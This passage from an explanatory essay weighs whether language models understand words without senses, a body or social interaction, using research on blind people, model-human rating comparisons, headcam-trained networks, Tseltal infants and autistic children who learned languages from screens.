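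Harnad's reply is that human readers already have some grounded words to build on. Luke has never met Peano, but he has met people, has counted things and knows what it is to be wrong. The historian has seen villages. A text-only model has no grounded words to start from, and no human has ever learned a language without any. Izzy would be the test case, but is imaginary. So the human evidence shows that a word can refer without its user having experience of that particular thing, but it can't show that a word can refer when its user has no experience of anything.

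It isn't clear, however, that Luke's word refers because of his starting stock. His acquaintance with people helps him infer that Peano had parents and is probably dead, but that is competence. The history of the name makes it refer to Peano rather than to Gödel. Luke's acquaintance with people can't do this, since he is no more acquainted with one than with the other. If reference requires grounded words, it is probably because Luke needs them to take part in a chain at all, and this brings back the dispute about intentions.

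The remaining test is to supply the missing link between words and things. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick (2022) gave GPT-3, which had learned only from text, a few colour names with the numerical codes that computers use to display those colours. It then produced good codes for other colour names. In 2023, Merullo and colleagues connected an image network to a language model by a simple linear mapping, and the language model could then often caption images accurately. A few examples or a simple mapping could hardly have taught the models how all these things are related, so the models must already have represented those relations.

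But the link may supply something too. Before Patel and Pavlick gave their examples, GPT-3 had an arrangement of colour words but nothing in the task to connect it to the codes. In terms of Newman's objection, the examples help to pick out one pairing of words with codes from many. If "red" in GPT-3's output already referred to red through the word's history, the examples gave the model a new way to apply it, as when someone who has always talked about beeches learns to recognise one. If reference depends only on the model's own abilities, the examples supplied the connection. Both descriptions predict the same codes, so the experiment can't decide between them.

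Adding pictures doesn't guarantee that a model's states refer to anything in Coelho Mollo and Millière's sense either. Their example is CLIP, a 2021 model that learned to match images with captions. It connects the word "dog" to pictures of dogs, but its training only rewarded it for matching each picture with its original caption, even if that caption was false. They contrast it with an agent that Felix Hill and colleagues (2020) trained in a simulated room. The agent looked at an unfamiliar object, received the text "This is a dax", and was rewarded only if it later picked up the dax from among other objects that had changed places. The room was virtual and the agent's vocabulary was tiny, but Coelho Mollo and Millière have little doubt that its word "dax" referred to something.

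## What is missing without sight, touch and movement?

Even if the word "strawberry" in a chatbot's answer refers to strawberries, the chatbot may know less about them than someone who has picked them. A model trained only on text has never seen red, smelled ripe fruit or felt how much pressure a berry can take before it bursts. On one view, understanding requires this kind of contact, which researchers call sensorimotor grounding. People blind from birth lack one part of it, sight, and still understand much of language.

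### What a blind child means by "look"

The philosopher John Locke thought that no explanation could make a blind person understand light or colour. In the 1930s, some psychologists called blind people's use of visual words "verbalism", because they thought the words were empty of meaning. Critics now say much the same about language models.

Landau and Gleitman followed three blind children from about 18 months to five years in *The Meaning of Vision-Related Terms To A Blind Child* (1984). They developed the work into a book, *Language and Experience* (1985). After a mild initial delay, the children's speech developed normally, and they said "look" and "see" by about 30 months, as early as sighted children do. To find out what the words meant to the children, Landau and Gleitman tested one of them, a three-year-old girl, alongside four blindfolded sighted three-year-olds.

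When asked to touch a table, all the children tapped or banged it. When asked to look at it, the blindfolded sighted children turned their covered eyes towards it, while the blind girl kept her head still and ran her hands all over it. When told to touch the table but not look at it, she banged it, and when told she could now look, she explored its surfaces. The sighted children couldn't apply "look" to their hands. When asked to look at the table with their hands, they again turned their eyes to it and moved their hands aimlessly, for example by putting their palms together as if praying.

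The girl also knew that "look" and "see" mean something different for sighted people. To let her mother touch an object, she put it in her mother's hand, but to let her see it, she usually held it up at a distance. She turned round to show the back of her trousers. When told to make sure her mother couldn't see an object, she put her body between them. She had evidently worked out that sighted people see at a distance, in a particular direction, and not through obstacles.

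To see how she could have learned this, Landau and Gleitman analysed 15 hours of video of the girl with her mother. The mother tended to say "look" when something was within the girl's reach, but she did the same with nearly every other common verb, including "put" and "play". The sentences were more informative. The mother said "Let's see if Granny's home" but never "Let's put if Granny's home". The sentence patterns, combined with whether an object was nearby, were enough to tell each common verb from all the others. A text also contains the sentence patterns, but it doesn't put an object within the reader's reach.

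These detailed tests involved only one child, so they show that a blind child can learn what seeing is, but they don't show that every blind child does.

### Verbs of sight and light

Bedny, Koster-Hale and colleagues (2019), in *There's more to "sparkle" than meets the eye*, tested much finer distinctions in adults. They asked 25 people blind from birth and 22 sighted people to rate how similar two verbs are in meaning, from 1 to 7. Each person rated 2,041 pairs, such as "peek" and "stare". They then compared each group's average ratings with those of 266 other sighted people, using a correlation, which is 1 if two sets of ratings put the pairs in the same order and about 0 if they are unrelated.

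For verbs of looking, the correlation was 0.81 for the blind group and 0.84 for the sighted group. For verbs of light, such as "glow" and "sparkle", it was 0.93 and 0.91. Both groups separated long, intense looks ("stare", "gawk") from brief ones ("glance", "peek"), and both arranged the light verbs by how bright and how steady the light is. The groups differed only on verbs of touch and sound, where blind people agreed with one another more than sighted people did. Bedny and colleagues suspect this is because blind people have more occasion to use these verbs.

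They consider the objection that blind participants may have relied on which words tend to occur together, without understanding them. They reply that similarity ratings also predict how people do on other tasks, that blind people use visual words sensibly in conversation, and that blind and sighted people use the same brain regions to draw inferences from sentences about seeing. The first two replies would also count in favour of a language model that did equally well, but the third would not.

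### Where blind and sighted people disagree

Blind people's knowledge of how particular things look is patchier. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, asked 20 people blind from birth and 20 sighted people to sort cards naming 30 animals into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. They also scored how easily sighted people could put each feature into words, with higher scores when people described their piles briefly and in the same terms as one another.

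| Feature | Correlation between blind and sighted groups | How easily sighted people described it |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Blind people did worst on colour, although it is the easiest aspect of appearance to describe. If they learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have done best on it. Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer what an animal looks like from the kind of animal it is. They can infer that a robin has wings and feathers from the fact that it is a bird, but knowing that an animal is a bear isn't enough to infer that it is white.

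The mistakes fit this explanation. When asked whether a parrot, a giraffe or an ostrich differs most in shape from the other two, 65% of sighted people chose the parrot and 63% of blind people chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Almost half of the blind participants thought that rhinos have fur, as most land mammals do. The same reasoning led 55% of the blind participants to say that sharks have scales, whereas 75% of sighted people said skin. Sharks do have scales, but they are too fine to see easily.

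Locke's explanation also remains possible. A sighted person who hears that polar bears are white can remember what white looks like, while a blind person can only connect the word "white" with the words "polar bears". Roundness is different because blind people know it from touch.

*Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, 2025) tested the inference more directly by asking how many colours various objects are likely to have. People blind from birth gave a fairy tale book more colours than an instruction manual and explained that colours catch a child's attention. Their estimates correlated on average at 0.59 with those of a sighted group, compared with 0.72 between sighted people. A text-only version of GPT-4 reached about 0.5 with both blind and sighted people. It explained its estimate for manuals with the words "Most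 I've seen", as a sighted writer might, so its explanation is poor evidence of how it arrived at the number.

Language models are more accurate than blind people on some facts about appearance, since a model trained on millions of descriptions has less need to infer them. Hauptman and colleagues mention that GPT-4 gives "pink" as the color of axolotls, a kind of salamander, whereas in an earlier study only half of the blind participants called bananas yellow and polar bears white.

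Blind people also have four other senses and a body that moves, which they seem to use to make up for some of what they miss. Dutriaux and Bottini (2025), in *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals*, had people memorise phrases with their hands either at rest or behind their backs. Both blind and sighted people remembered fewer phrases like "to take a guitar" with their hands behind them. For phrases like "to see a guitar", hand position affected only blind people, who remembered more with their hands behind them. It is unclear why they remembered more, but "see" apparently has some connection with the hands for people who explore by touch. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences in Blind and Sighted Individuals* (2025) found that blind people use gestures less often than sighted people to represent animals, but just as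 often to represent objects they can handle.

Helen Keller, who lost both sight and hearing at 19 months, learned language through touch. Her case shows that understanding language doesn't require sight, but it doesn't show that someone could understand language without any senses at all, or without movement.

### Which features models get from text

Language models can be tested for these gaps because psychologists have collected ratings of how people experience thousands of things. In *Large language models without grounding*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of four models with human ratings of about 4,442 words. In one set, the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated features such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine something is. In the other, the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated how much they experience something through each of six senses (including sensations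 inside the body) and through actions with five parts of the body.

The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini, which are from 2022 and 2023 and several generations behind current ones. For each feature, the researchers tested whether a model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with each other. The table gives the number of comparisons in which they found no evidence of lower agreement.

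| Kind of feature | Example of a question | All four models | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-sensory | How exciting is "flower"? | 16 of 28 | 7 of 7 |
| Sensory | How much do you experience "flower" by smelling? | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
| Motor | How much do you experience "flower" through actions with your torso? | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

The models did best on features least related to the senses and worst on features related to movement. The result changed little when the researchers controlled for how concrete the words were. They suggest that the models may have done poorly on movement because people rarely write about how they move, or because knowledge of movement depends on having a body. More text could solve the first problem but not the second.

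The ratings measure something narrower than understanding a word. A gardener may understand the word "flower" without knowing how much other people use their torsos when they interact with flowers. A model that misjudges this lacks some knowledge of human experience, but it may still know that flowers wilt without water and make a poor gift for someone with hay fever.

Xu, Peng and colleagues also looked for an effect of learning from pictures. They classify GPT-4 and Gemini as trained on images and text, and GPT-3.5 and PaLM as trained on text alone. GPT-4's answers agreed with people's more than GPT-3.5's did, especially on features closely associated with vision. The strength of that association accounted for 70% of the variation between features in how much agreement improved. For Gemini and PaLM, the figure was 26%.

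This comparison is only suggestive, because OpenAI changed much more than the images between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Agreement with individual people also improved on taste, which pictures don't convey, rising from 2.8 standard deviations below the level at which people agree with each other to almost that level. Researchers also disagree about what GPT-4 learned from, since Hauptman and colleagues describe the version they used as trained only on text.

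### What comes to mind first

More recently, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on abstract words. People can't see or touch justice, but the word may remind them of a courtroom, anger at a cheat or a quarrel over who got the bigger slice. The researchers asked each model for four things that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns. They sorted the answers into sensation and movement, emotion and other inner states, social life, and mere verbal association. They then checked whether the same words prompted the same kinds of answer in models and in people.

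The best model had an average correlation of 0.38 with people, whereas two groups of people would be expected to reach about 0.97. In a second experiment with 235 abstract words and different categories, the best models reached 0.37, compared with 0.92 between groups of people. Models gave far more verbal associations than people did and mentioned far fewer emotions and inner states. Larger models were no closer to people, and the models resembled each other more than they resembled people.

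The human figures are a demanding standard because they come from comparing group averages, and a single person's four answers would match the group less closely. The people in the first experiment also answered in German, while the models answered in English. But neither difference seems large enough to explain such a gap, and the German answers don't affect the second experiment.

The models did much better in Chlapanis and colleagues' third experiment, which asked them directly to rate how strongly 751 nouns relate to things like colour, emotion and morality. The best model's ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with people's, compared with about 0.87 between groups of people, and larger models did better. On the 93 words that the first and third experiments shared, models reached 78% of the human level when giving ratings but only 32% when answering freely. This suggests that the models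 contain a good deal of information about the feelings and sensations connected with a word, but don't use it in free answers as people do.

Blind people show a milder version of this. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* (2025) describes a study by Andrew Connolly and colleagues in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables but did not use colour to sort them into groups. They knew that bananas are yellow but didn't treat the colour as important, and few people would say that they didn't understand the word "banana".

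Lack of experience may not be the only cause of the gap between the models and people. Base models were moderately closer to people than models that had been through post-training, which usually teaches a model to answer like a helpful reference work. This comparison is imperfect, because base models need examples in the prompt to do the task at all. Models that could process images still showed a gap.

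Other evidence suggests that relying on words can affect competence. USC Chan, an occupational therapy school, reports on an experiment in which people and ChatGPT had to explain colour metaphors. ChatGPT appealed to physical experience less often than people did. It also failed more often on unfamiliar metaphors such as "the meeting made him burgundy", which readers can't interpret by remembering earlier uses.

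### Human-like concepts from language alone

Models trained only on text do surprisingly well on tests of how concepts relate to one another. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, gave models a description, such as "a round, glowing object that hangs in the night sky", and asked for the word. Given 24 examples of the task, the open model LLaMA3-70B produced exactly the right word 89% of the time.

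The researchers then used the model's activations for each description to calculate how similarly it treats any two concepts. For a standard list of 999 word pairs, these similarities correlated with human ratings at 0.78, compared with 0.46 for an older kind of word vector. In another test, people saw pictures of three objects and chose the odd one out. The model's similarities predicted their choice 52% of the time, where guessing would give 33%. The model had only descriptions, so some of the choices it missed may have depended on what the objects looked like.

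This is consistent with the results on sensory features. A model can rate a lemon as more like a lime than a hammer without accurately estimating how strongly people associate lemons with smell. People learn about lemons from many partly overlapping sources, including their taste, their place in the supermarket and their use in recipes. Text conveys enough of this for a model to judge roughly how similar lemons are to other things, but it is less informative about any one sense.

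### A model that saw what one child saw

Even with a perfect arrangement of concepts, a model could not find the lemon in a photograph without some experience of words together with things. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024), Vong, Wang and colleagues tested how much a fairly simple network could learn from one child's experience. The child wore a head-mounted camera from time to time between the ages of 6 and 25 months, and the researchers used 61 hours of recordings. According to *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning* (2025), these contained 600,285 video frames and 37,500 utterances addressed to the child.

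The network converts a frame and a written transcript of an utterance into two rows of numbers and gives the pair a score s, which is higher the more similar the rows are. Training raises the score of frames and utterances that occurred together and lowers the score of other combinations. Leaving out a scaling constant, the probability that utterance u goes with a frame is

P(u | frame) = exp(s for u) ÷ sum of exp(s) over all the utterances being compared

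Suppose the child is looking at a ball, and the scores are 2 for "throw the ball", 1 for "where's the cat?" and 0 for "time for lunch". The probability of the right utterance is then e² ÷ (e² + e¹ + e⁰), or about 0.67. The loss is calculated from this probability as in next-token prediction, but the network has to predict which words go with a scene rather than which word comes next.

In the main test, the network received a word such as "ball" and chose among four frames from the child's recordings. It was right about 62% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. The network had therefore learned many connections between words and things from a small part of one childhood, without any built-in knowledge of language. But it had trouble applying them to pictures that looked quite different from the child's surroundings. When objects were shown against a plain white background, it was right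 only about 35% of the time.

Researchers have since addressed some objections to this experiment, including that the result might be peculiar to one child. Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning through a child's egocentric input*, repeated the work with more than 500 hours of automatically transcribed recordings from three children.

Networks trained on recordings from a child's point of view also differ from the child in going through the same year hundreds of times, in random order. In *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026), a network learned from a single pass through the recordings in their original order, though it could revisit a store of earlier material. It came much closer than other single-pass methods to the accuracy achieved with unlimited repetition.

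Parents also often mention things that are out of view at that moment. *Objects Before Words* (2026) describes a network that tracks objects through the seconds around each utterance instead of using a single frame. This raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points over the original network.

Some differences from children remain. *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (2026) points out that the original experiment didn't separate learning to see from learning which words go with what. When the researchers started from networks that could already process images, the networks learned well from more data, but their learning followed a very different course from children's. The original network received written words, so it never had to pick them out of a stream of speech. It also benefited from the child's choices. A toddler curious about a ball turns towards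 it, picks it up and fills the camera's view with it, whereas the network only received the resulting pictures.

The experiment is good evidence that a learner can connect common nouns with objects using a fairly general method. It provides much less evidence about understanding sentences, because the network only matched words with pictures and never had to answer a question.

### A lack of understanding, or of one kind of knowledge?

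Text-only models lack senses and a body. But many current models have been trained on pictures and sound, so it is no longer accurate to say they have never seen anything. Most still have nothing like touch, taste or smell.

Blindness leaves language almost intact and mainly affects knowledge of how particular things look. Language models' agreement with people falls as features depend more on the senses and the body, and GPT-4 matched people on all seven non-sensory features. This pattern fits a shortage of one kind of knowledge much better than a general lack of understanding, which we would expect to make models do badly on all kinds of concepts. The gap between models and people on abstract words fits less neatly, but most of it disappears when researchers ask directly about feelings and sensations.

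The missing knowledge can still affect competence. People seldom write down what everyone knows from having a body, such as how a key feels just before it snaps in the lock. A text-only model may be excellent at summarising a contract but unreliable when someone describes an odd catch in their shoulder. Failing at the second task is a reason to distrust the model on similar questions, but not to distrust its summary of the contract.

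Images help most with knowledge of how things look. A model that has learned from them can identify a lemon in a picture and also describe one, and the comparison of GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 suggests that it may also judge visual features more as people do. Video adds information about how things move and change, and the recordings from children's cameras show that a model can learn to connect words with objects from even a modest amount of it. Neither images nor video give a model the experience of doing something and feeling the result.

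Robot data could supply some of that, since they record a machine's own movements and what followed. They don't guarantee a general grasp of action, because the robot-control models in *The Imitator Game* mostly failed at tasks they had not been trained on. But they could help explain why language models do so badly on motor features. Researchers could train two copies of a model, one with robot data and one with an equal amount of text about movement, and ask both how people use their hands, legs and torsos. If the extra text helped as much as the robot data, the problem would be what people leave unwritten rather than the lack of a body.

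## Do children need live interaction and joint attention?

In the recordings that trained Vong and colleagues' network, adults were speaking to a child who could look where they looked, answer them or wander off, none of which the network could do. Many psychologists think children must take part in conversation to learn a language. Bender and Koller rely on their work to reject the claim, sometimes made by people who expect models to learn meaning from text, that children learn language just by hearing it. They cite evidence that children don't learn from television and recordings, and that they learn words through joint attention, in which two people attend to the same thing and each is aware that the other does.

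### Mandarin from a person and from a screen

Young infants can tell apart speech sounds from any language, but between 6 and 12 months they become much worse at hearing differences that their own language doesn't use. Kuhl, Tsao and Liu (2003), in *Foreign-Language Experience in Infancy*, tested whether a little exposure to Mandarin could reverse this loss.

American infants just over nine months old came to a laboratory 12 times in four weeks. In each session, a Mandarin speaker read to them from children's books for 10 minutes and played with toys for 15, making eye contact and using their names. A second group had the same sessions in English. Two more groups got the Mandarin from recordings of the same speakers. One watched videos filmed so that the speaker seemed to be looking at the infant, and the other heard only the sound.

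Afterwards, the infants heard one Mandarin syllable over and over. They had learned that when it changed to a similar one, a mechanical toy, such as a bear beating a drum, would start to move. Infants who noticed the change turned to look for the toy. Their score was the average of how often they turned when the syllable changed and how often they didn't turn when it stayed the same, so guessing would give 50%.

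| Sessions | Infants who finished | Attention during sessions (1 to 5) | Result on the Mandarin syllables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live Mandarin | 10 | 3.5 | 65.7% |
| Live English | 11 | 3.6 | 56.7% |
| Mandarin on video | 15 | 2.8 | no better than live English |
| Mandarin, sound only | 13 | 1.5 | no better than live English |

After five hours with a live speaker, the American infants did as well as infants of about the same age in Taiwan who had heard Mandarin all their lives. The same amount of time with recordings had no measurable effect, although the recordings contained about 50% more syllables than the live sessions.

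The groups were small, but the difference between live and recorded Mandarin was clear. Kuhl and colleagues suggest that a live person holds an infant's attention and makes the infant want to learn, and that infants follow a speaker's gaze to the toy or picture being talked about, which may help them pick out words. The experiment can't separate these explanations. The infants paid less attention to the recordings, and may have learned less for that reason alone. But the video group paid more attention than the sound-only group and still learned no more.

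The University of Washington's announcement at the time, *Researchers learning about language learning* (2003), quotes Kuhl as saying of the recordings, "That's not how infants learn language." The experiment supports a narrower claim, because it tested whether infants could tell two consonants apart, which they can do without understanding a word of Mandarin. A model that learns from text never has to distinguish speech sounds, because writing has already divided speech into letters or characters.

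Infants can learn other things from recordings. Saffran and colleagues' eight-month-olds picked out the words in two minutes of speech from a loudspeaker. Kuhl and colleagues point out that such experiments use a few artificial words, whereas the infants in their own study had to find two consonants among tens of thousands of natural syllables. But *Plasticity after perceptual narrowing for voice perception* describes two studies with richer material. In one, infants of 8 to 10 months regained the ability to tell apart faces of another race after three weeks of daily videos. In the other, 12-month-olds regained their sensitivity to foreign musical rhythms from a CD that played at home during their parents' normal routines. So infants of this age can learn some complex patterns without a partner, and speech sounds may be a special case.

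### German television

Bender and Koller's other evidence about recordings is an observation that Dutch children who watch German television by themselves don't learn German. The observation comes from a 1976 paper by Catherine Snow and colleagues about how Dutch mothers of different social classes talk to their children. As Bender and Koller acknowledge, the paper mentions the television only in passing. Snow and colleagues did not test the children's German or record how much German television the children watched, so other researchers would have to check the observation.

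Later research supports part of it. Kuhl and colleagues cite a review that found preschoolers can learn particular words from television but don't acquire grammar from it. *Reducing harm and promoting positive media use strategies* describes a "video deficit", meaning that very young children consistently learn less from a screen than from similar events in real life. They learn more if an adult watches with them and comments as in ordinary conversation.

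One explanation is that a person in a recording can't respond to the child. Researchers can test this with video calls, where the person on the screen can respond. According to *Let's Chat*, a study of toddlers, a responsive person on the screen was not enough for them to learn words from video. It also cites observations of infants aged 6 to 24 months on video calls with a grandparent. The more often the mother, who was in the room, drew attention to things, the more often the infant did so. Infants may have to learn that someone on a screen can share their attention, and the adult beside them may teach them this.

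In 1971 the psychologist Susan Ervin-Tripp discussed two hearing children of deaf parents who had watched a great deal of television but, at the age of three, could neither speak nor understand speech. This is the most worrying case for anyone who thinks exposure to language is enough to learn it. But people in programmes for adults mostly talk about things that aren't on the screen, so the case doesn't show whether the children needed someone to talk with or just speech that matched what they could see.

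### Joint attention and vocabulary

Michael Tomasello and Michael Farrar published the best-known study of joint attention and word learning in 1986. *The Constructionist Approach Offers a Useful Lens on Language Learning*, by Goldberg and Abbot-Smith, summarises the main result, which is that 15-month-olds whose parents were more likely to name things the child was already attending to had larger vocabularies at 21 months.

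This correlation could have other explanations. It may be easier to follow the attention of a child who learns words quickly, or parents who watch their children closely may also help them in many other ways. Tomasello and Farrar therefore added a small experiment in which an adult taught new words to ten 17-month-olds. The children learned a word better when the adult named something they were already looking at than when the adult tried to redirect their attention.

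Together, the two results are good evidence that joint attention helps children learn the names of things, but they don't show that children need it. All the children in the study had parents who shared their attention at least sometimes, so we need a different kind of evidence to find out what happens when parents rarely do.

### Infants whom adults rarely address

In the Tseltal Maya villages of Chiapas, in southern Mexico, mothers carry their infants on their backs for most of the day and seldom speak to them. In *Early Language Experience in a Tseltal Mayan Village*, Casillas, Brown and Levinson (2020) measured how often young children there are spoken to. They recorded ten children under about three years old for a day each, using a sound recorder and a small camera that took a photograph every 30 seconds, and transcribed an hour of clips from each recording.

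In the randomly chosen clips, people spoke to the child for an average of 3.63 minutes an hour and to somebody else for 21.05. Estimates of speech to the child are at least three times as high in the United States and Canada. Yet the Tseltal children began to babble in syllables, say words and combine words at about the same ages as Western children. At around their first birthday, 58% of their vocalisations were speech-like, compared with about 60% among American children.

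These milestones are coarse, and ten children of different ages provide only one or two examples of each. A child who says a first word on time may still know fewer words than an American child of the same age. The recordings also don't show what the children understood.

Foushee and Srinivasan (2024), in *Infants who are rarely spoken to nevertheless understand many words*, tested comprehension in 21 Tseltal infants aged 5 to 15 months, none of whom could walk yet. Each infant sat on their mother's lap in front of two screens, one showing, for example, a baby and the other an ear of corn. The mother heard a sentence such as "Where is the corn?" through headphones and repeated it aloud. She kept her eyes closed so she couldn't give the answer away by looking at it.

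An infant might simply like looking at babies, so the researchers calculated a difference for each pair of pictures:

score = share of time spent looking at the baby when the mother names the baby − share of time spent looking at the baby when she names the corn

If an infant looks at the baby 60% of the time in the first case and 48% in the second, the score is 0.12. An infant who knows neither word should score about 0. The average was 0.11, and 17 of the 21 infants scored above 0. Foushee and Srinivasan set their results beside those of an earlier American study that used the same measure:

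| Age | Tseltal infants | American infants |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 9 months | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| 10 to 13 months | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| 14 to 16 months | 0.25 | 0.29 |

They caution against comparing the two groups directly because the infants differ in much more than how often adults speak to them, and each Tseltal figure comes from only a few infants. But if infants learned words mainly from speech addressed to them, the Tseltal infants should have been far behind, and they showed no sign of that.

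The infants could still have learned these nouns from the few minutes an hour when somebody did speak to them. Foushee and Srinivasan therefore also tested four respectful terms that Tseltal adults use to greet one another. The right term depends on the other person's age and sex, and none can be used to greet an infant, so infants can learn them only by overhearing. The infants saw two faces, such as an old woman's and a young man's, while the mother said one of the terms as if greeting somebody.

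The average score was 0.14, but only 15 infants had enough usable trials to calculate it, and the result fell just short of statistical significance. In a second analysis, which used more of the data, infants looked significantly more at the right face after hearing the term than before. This analysis counted looking time in slices of a fiftieth of a second. An infant looking at a face in one slice will nearly always be looking at it in the next, so the analysis probably overstates the certainty of the result. The experiment makes it likely that infants learn some words by overhearing, but it needs repeating with more infants.

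The evidence is stronger for older children. Goldberg and Abbot-Smith cite an experiment by Nameera Akhtar and colleagues (2001), in which children aged two and a half learned new names for objects and actions by listening to two adults talk to each other. Foushee and Srinivasan accept that children can do this by the age of two, but doubt that such experiments resemble ordinary life. The children usually had to learn a single word, which the adults stressed and repeated while looking or pointing at the object, and nothing else in the room distracted the children.

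Speech addressed to children may still be more useful than the same amount of overheard speech. In a Yucatec Maya village where adults also rarely talk to small children, toddlers who were spoken to with more varied words at 24 months had larger vocabularies at 35 months. According to Foushee and Srinivasan, no study has found that the amount of speech children overhear at home predicts how fast their vocabulary grows. So talking with children probably speeds up word learning in these villages too, but children there become fluent with far less of it than psychologists once thought necessary.

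### Learning to speak with little joint attention

Tseltal infants can still share attention with the people around them. Autistic children often share attention much less, and a low rate of joint attention in the second year is one of the main signs of autism. At about age three, 50% to 60% of autistic children speak little or not at all. By six or seven, 60% to 80% have learned to speak and understand speech, some of them better than most children their age.

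If children can't learn language without joint attention, the autistic children who learn to speak should be those who share attention more. Kissine, Saint-Denis and Mottron (2023), in *Language acquisition can be truly atypical in autism*, reviewed 71 studies to find out whether this is so:

| Finding | Number of studies | Studies with a strict diagnosis and a control for non-verbal IQ |
|---|---|---|
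| Joint attention predicts language well beyond the first words | 28 | 7 |
| Joint attention predicts only the first stages of language | 20 | not given |
| No clear link | 23 | 8 |

The right-hand column matters because a child with a higher IQ may be better at both language and joint attention, so the two would correlate even if neither affected the other. A loose diagnosis causes a similar problem, since a study may then include children with few signs of autism who share attention more and talk more than the rest. Kissine and colleagues think only two of the seven better studies in the first row unequivocally support a lasting role for joint attention.

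They conclude that joint attention makes an autistic child more likely to start speaking, but that some children reach an advanced level with very little of it. Counting studies is crude, because a small study can miss a link that exists. But some of the studies in the last row had 90 to 180 children, so small samples can't explain all the results in that row.

Goldberg and Abbot-Smith had criticised an earlier article by Mikhail Kissine that made a similar case. They argue that children learn language by working out what other people are attending to and trying to communicate. They say that the great majority of studies find a link between joint attention and language in autism, including some that Kissine had cited as evidence against one. Both sides cite a study by Deborah Anderson and colleagues (2007), which followed autistic children from the age of two to nine. Goldberg and Abbot-Smith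 quote its summary, which calls joint attention a strong predictor of how well the children eventually spoke. Kissine and colleagues point out that among children who learned to speak, joint attention was not consistently related to how fast their language grew.

Both descriptions can be true, because low joint attention may greatly raise the risk that a child never starts to talk but be a poor predictor of how well children do once they have started. Goldberg and Abbot-Smith themselves say that joint attention matters mostly at the beginning, because children can later use the words they know to work out new ones.

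Therapy provides a more direct test because it tries to change how much children share attention. Kissine and colleagues report that these therapies do increase joint attention, but that a 2020 analysis of many trials found no significant effect on language overall. We would expect this result if joint attention were partly a sign of something else that helps with language, or if the trials were too short for the benefit to show.

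It is also hard to decide what counts as a lack of joint attention. Researchers measure joint attention by whether a child looks where somebody points, or points and then checks that the other person is looking. An autistic child may notice what other people attend to without doing either. So the evidence shows that children can learn language with few visible signs of joint attention, but it is weaker evidence that they can learn it without joint attention.

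### Languages that nobody around the child speaks

Some autistic children use a language that they have heard only on screens. Researchers call this unexpected bilingualism. To find out how common it is, Gagnon, Ostrolenk and Mottron (2026), in *Early manifestations of unexpected bilingualism in minimally verbal autism*, questioned the parents and other carers of 296 children aged two to six in a mainly French-speaking part of Canada. They counted a child as unexpectedly bilingual if the child named letters or numbers in a language that nobody in their daily life spoke.

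By this criterion, 38.7% of the 119 autistic children were unexpectedly bilingual, compared with 14.7% of 102 children with other diagnoses and 12% of 75 typically developing children (Dolan, 2026, *Unexpected bilingualism is surprisingly common among young autistic children*). Carers said the autistic children had picked up the language only from sources such as videos, television and tablet games. Children who hardly spoke were as likely to be unexpectedly bilingual as those who spoke more.

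The criterion is low, because a child who can say "seven" at the sight of a 7 may know no other English. The figures also depend on how well carers remember which languages a child has heard from other people. The researchers did not follow the children after the age of six to see whether learning letters and numbers led to anything more.

A few studies describe children who went much further. Dumont, Belenger and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Unexpected Bilingualism in Autism*, studied 11 autistic children and teenagers from French-speaking homes where nobody used English day to day. None had learned it at school. Nine agreed to take a standard English test on which native speakers of each age average 100. Their scores ranged from 45 to 100, so at least one did as well as a typical native speaker. The mean was 67, and most were well below native speakers of their age, but they were also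 below average in French, where their mean score was 74.

Dumont and colleagues also played the participants an invented language in which the first word of a three-word sentence could determine the last. For example, a sentence that began with "fal" ended with "nuf", whatever came between them. English has similar patterns, such as the link between "she" and "runs" in "she often runs". The autistic participants who had learned English from screens picked up the pattern faster than both the other autistic participants and those without autism. They may have learned English because they were unusually good at statistical learning, or practice with an unfamiliar language may have made them better at statistical learning.

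*Screen language dominance* (Forsblom, Lyberg Åhlander and Sundstedt, 2026) describes a nine-year-old autistic girl in Finland, called Stella in the paper. Her family speaks Swedish, and she grew up in a mostly Swedish-speaking area. From the age of three to five she spoke only English, which she had learned from screens. She then switched to using only Swedish for several years. When speech therapists tested her at nine, her English was still stronger than her Swedish, although she had never had an English lesson and had received years of help with Swedish. By then she also used English in online games, so some of her later progress may have come from talking to other players.

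Goldberg and Abbot-Smith doubt that such cases show language learning without a social side. They re-examined a 2019 study by Kissine and colleagues of five autistic children in Tunisia who had learned Modern Standard Arabic from cartoons. People use this formal variety in writing and broadcasting but not at home. All five children held a conversation of 10 to 20 minutes with a researcher, which requires both people to attend to the same topic. They also understood the researcher's Tunisian Arabic, which they had learned from the people around them, and four of the five used it more than the formal variety. Finally, cartoon characters look at things and want things, so a child can learn by following what the characters attend to.

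These are good objections to the claim that the children learned language without any help from social understanding. But Goldberg and Abbot-Smith's account requires less than joint attention, in which the learner and the speaker are each aware of the other, and this matters for the comparison with models. On their account, the learner has to work out what the speaker is attending to, but the speaker needn't know that the learner exists.

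Christopher, an autistic man whom Neil Smith and Ianthi-Maria Tsimpli described in 1995, may be the human learner most like a language model. According to Kissine and colleagues, he was impressively good at teaching himself foreign languages, mostly from written material. But he already had a first language, which he could use to understand the new ones.

### What these learners still had

Every child in these cases had at least one of conversation, joint attention and company, so even together the cases don't show that children need none of the three.

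| Learner | What was scarce or missing | What remained |
|---|---|---|
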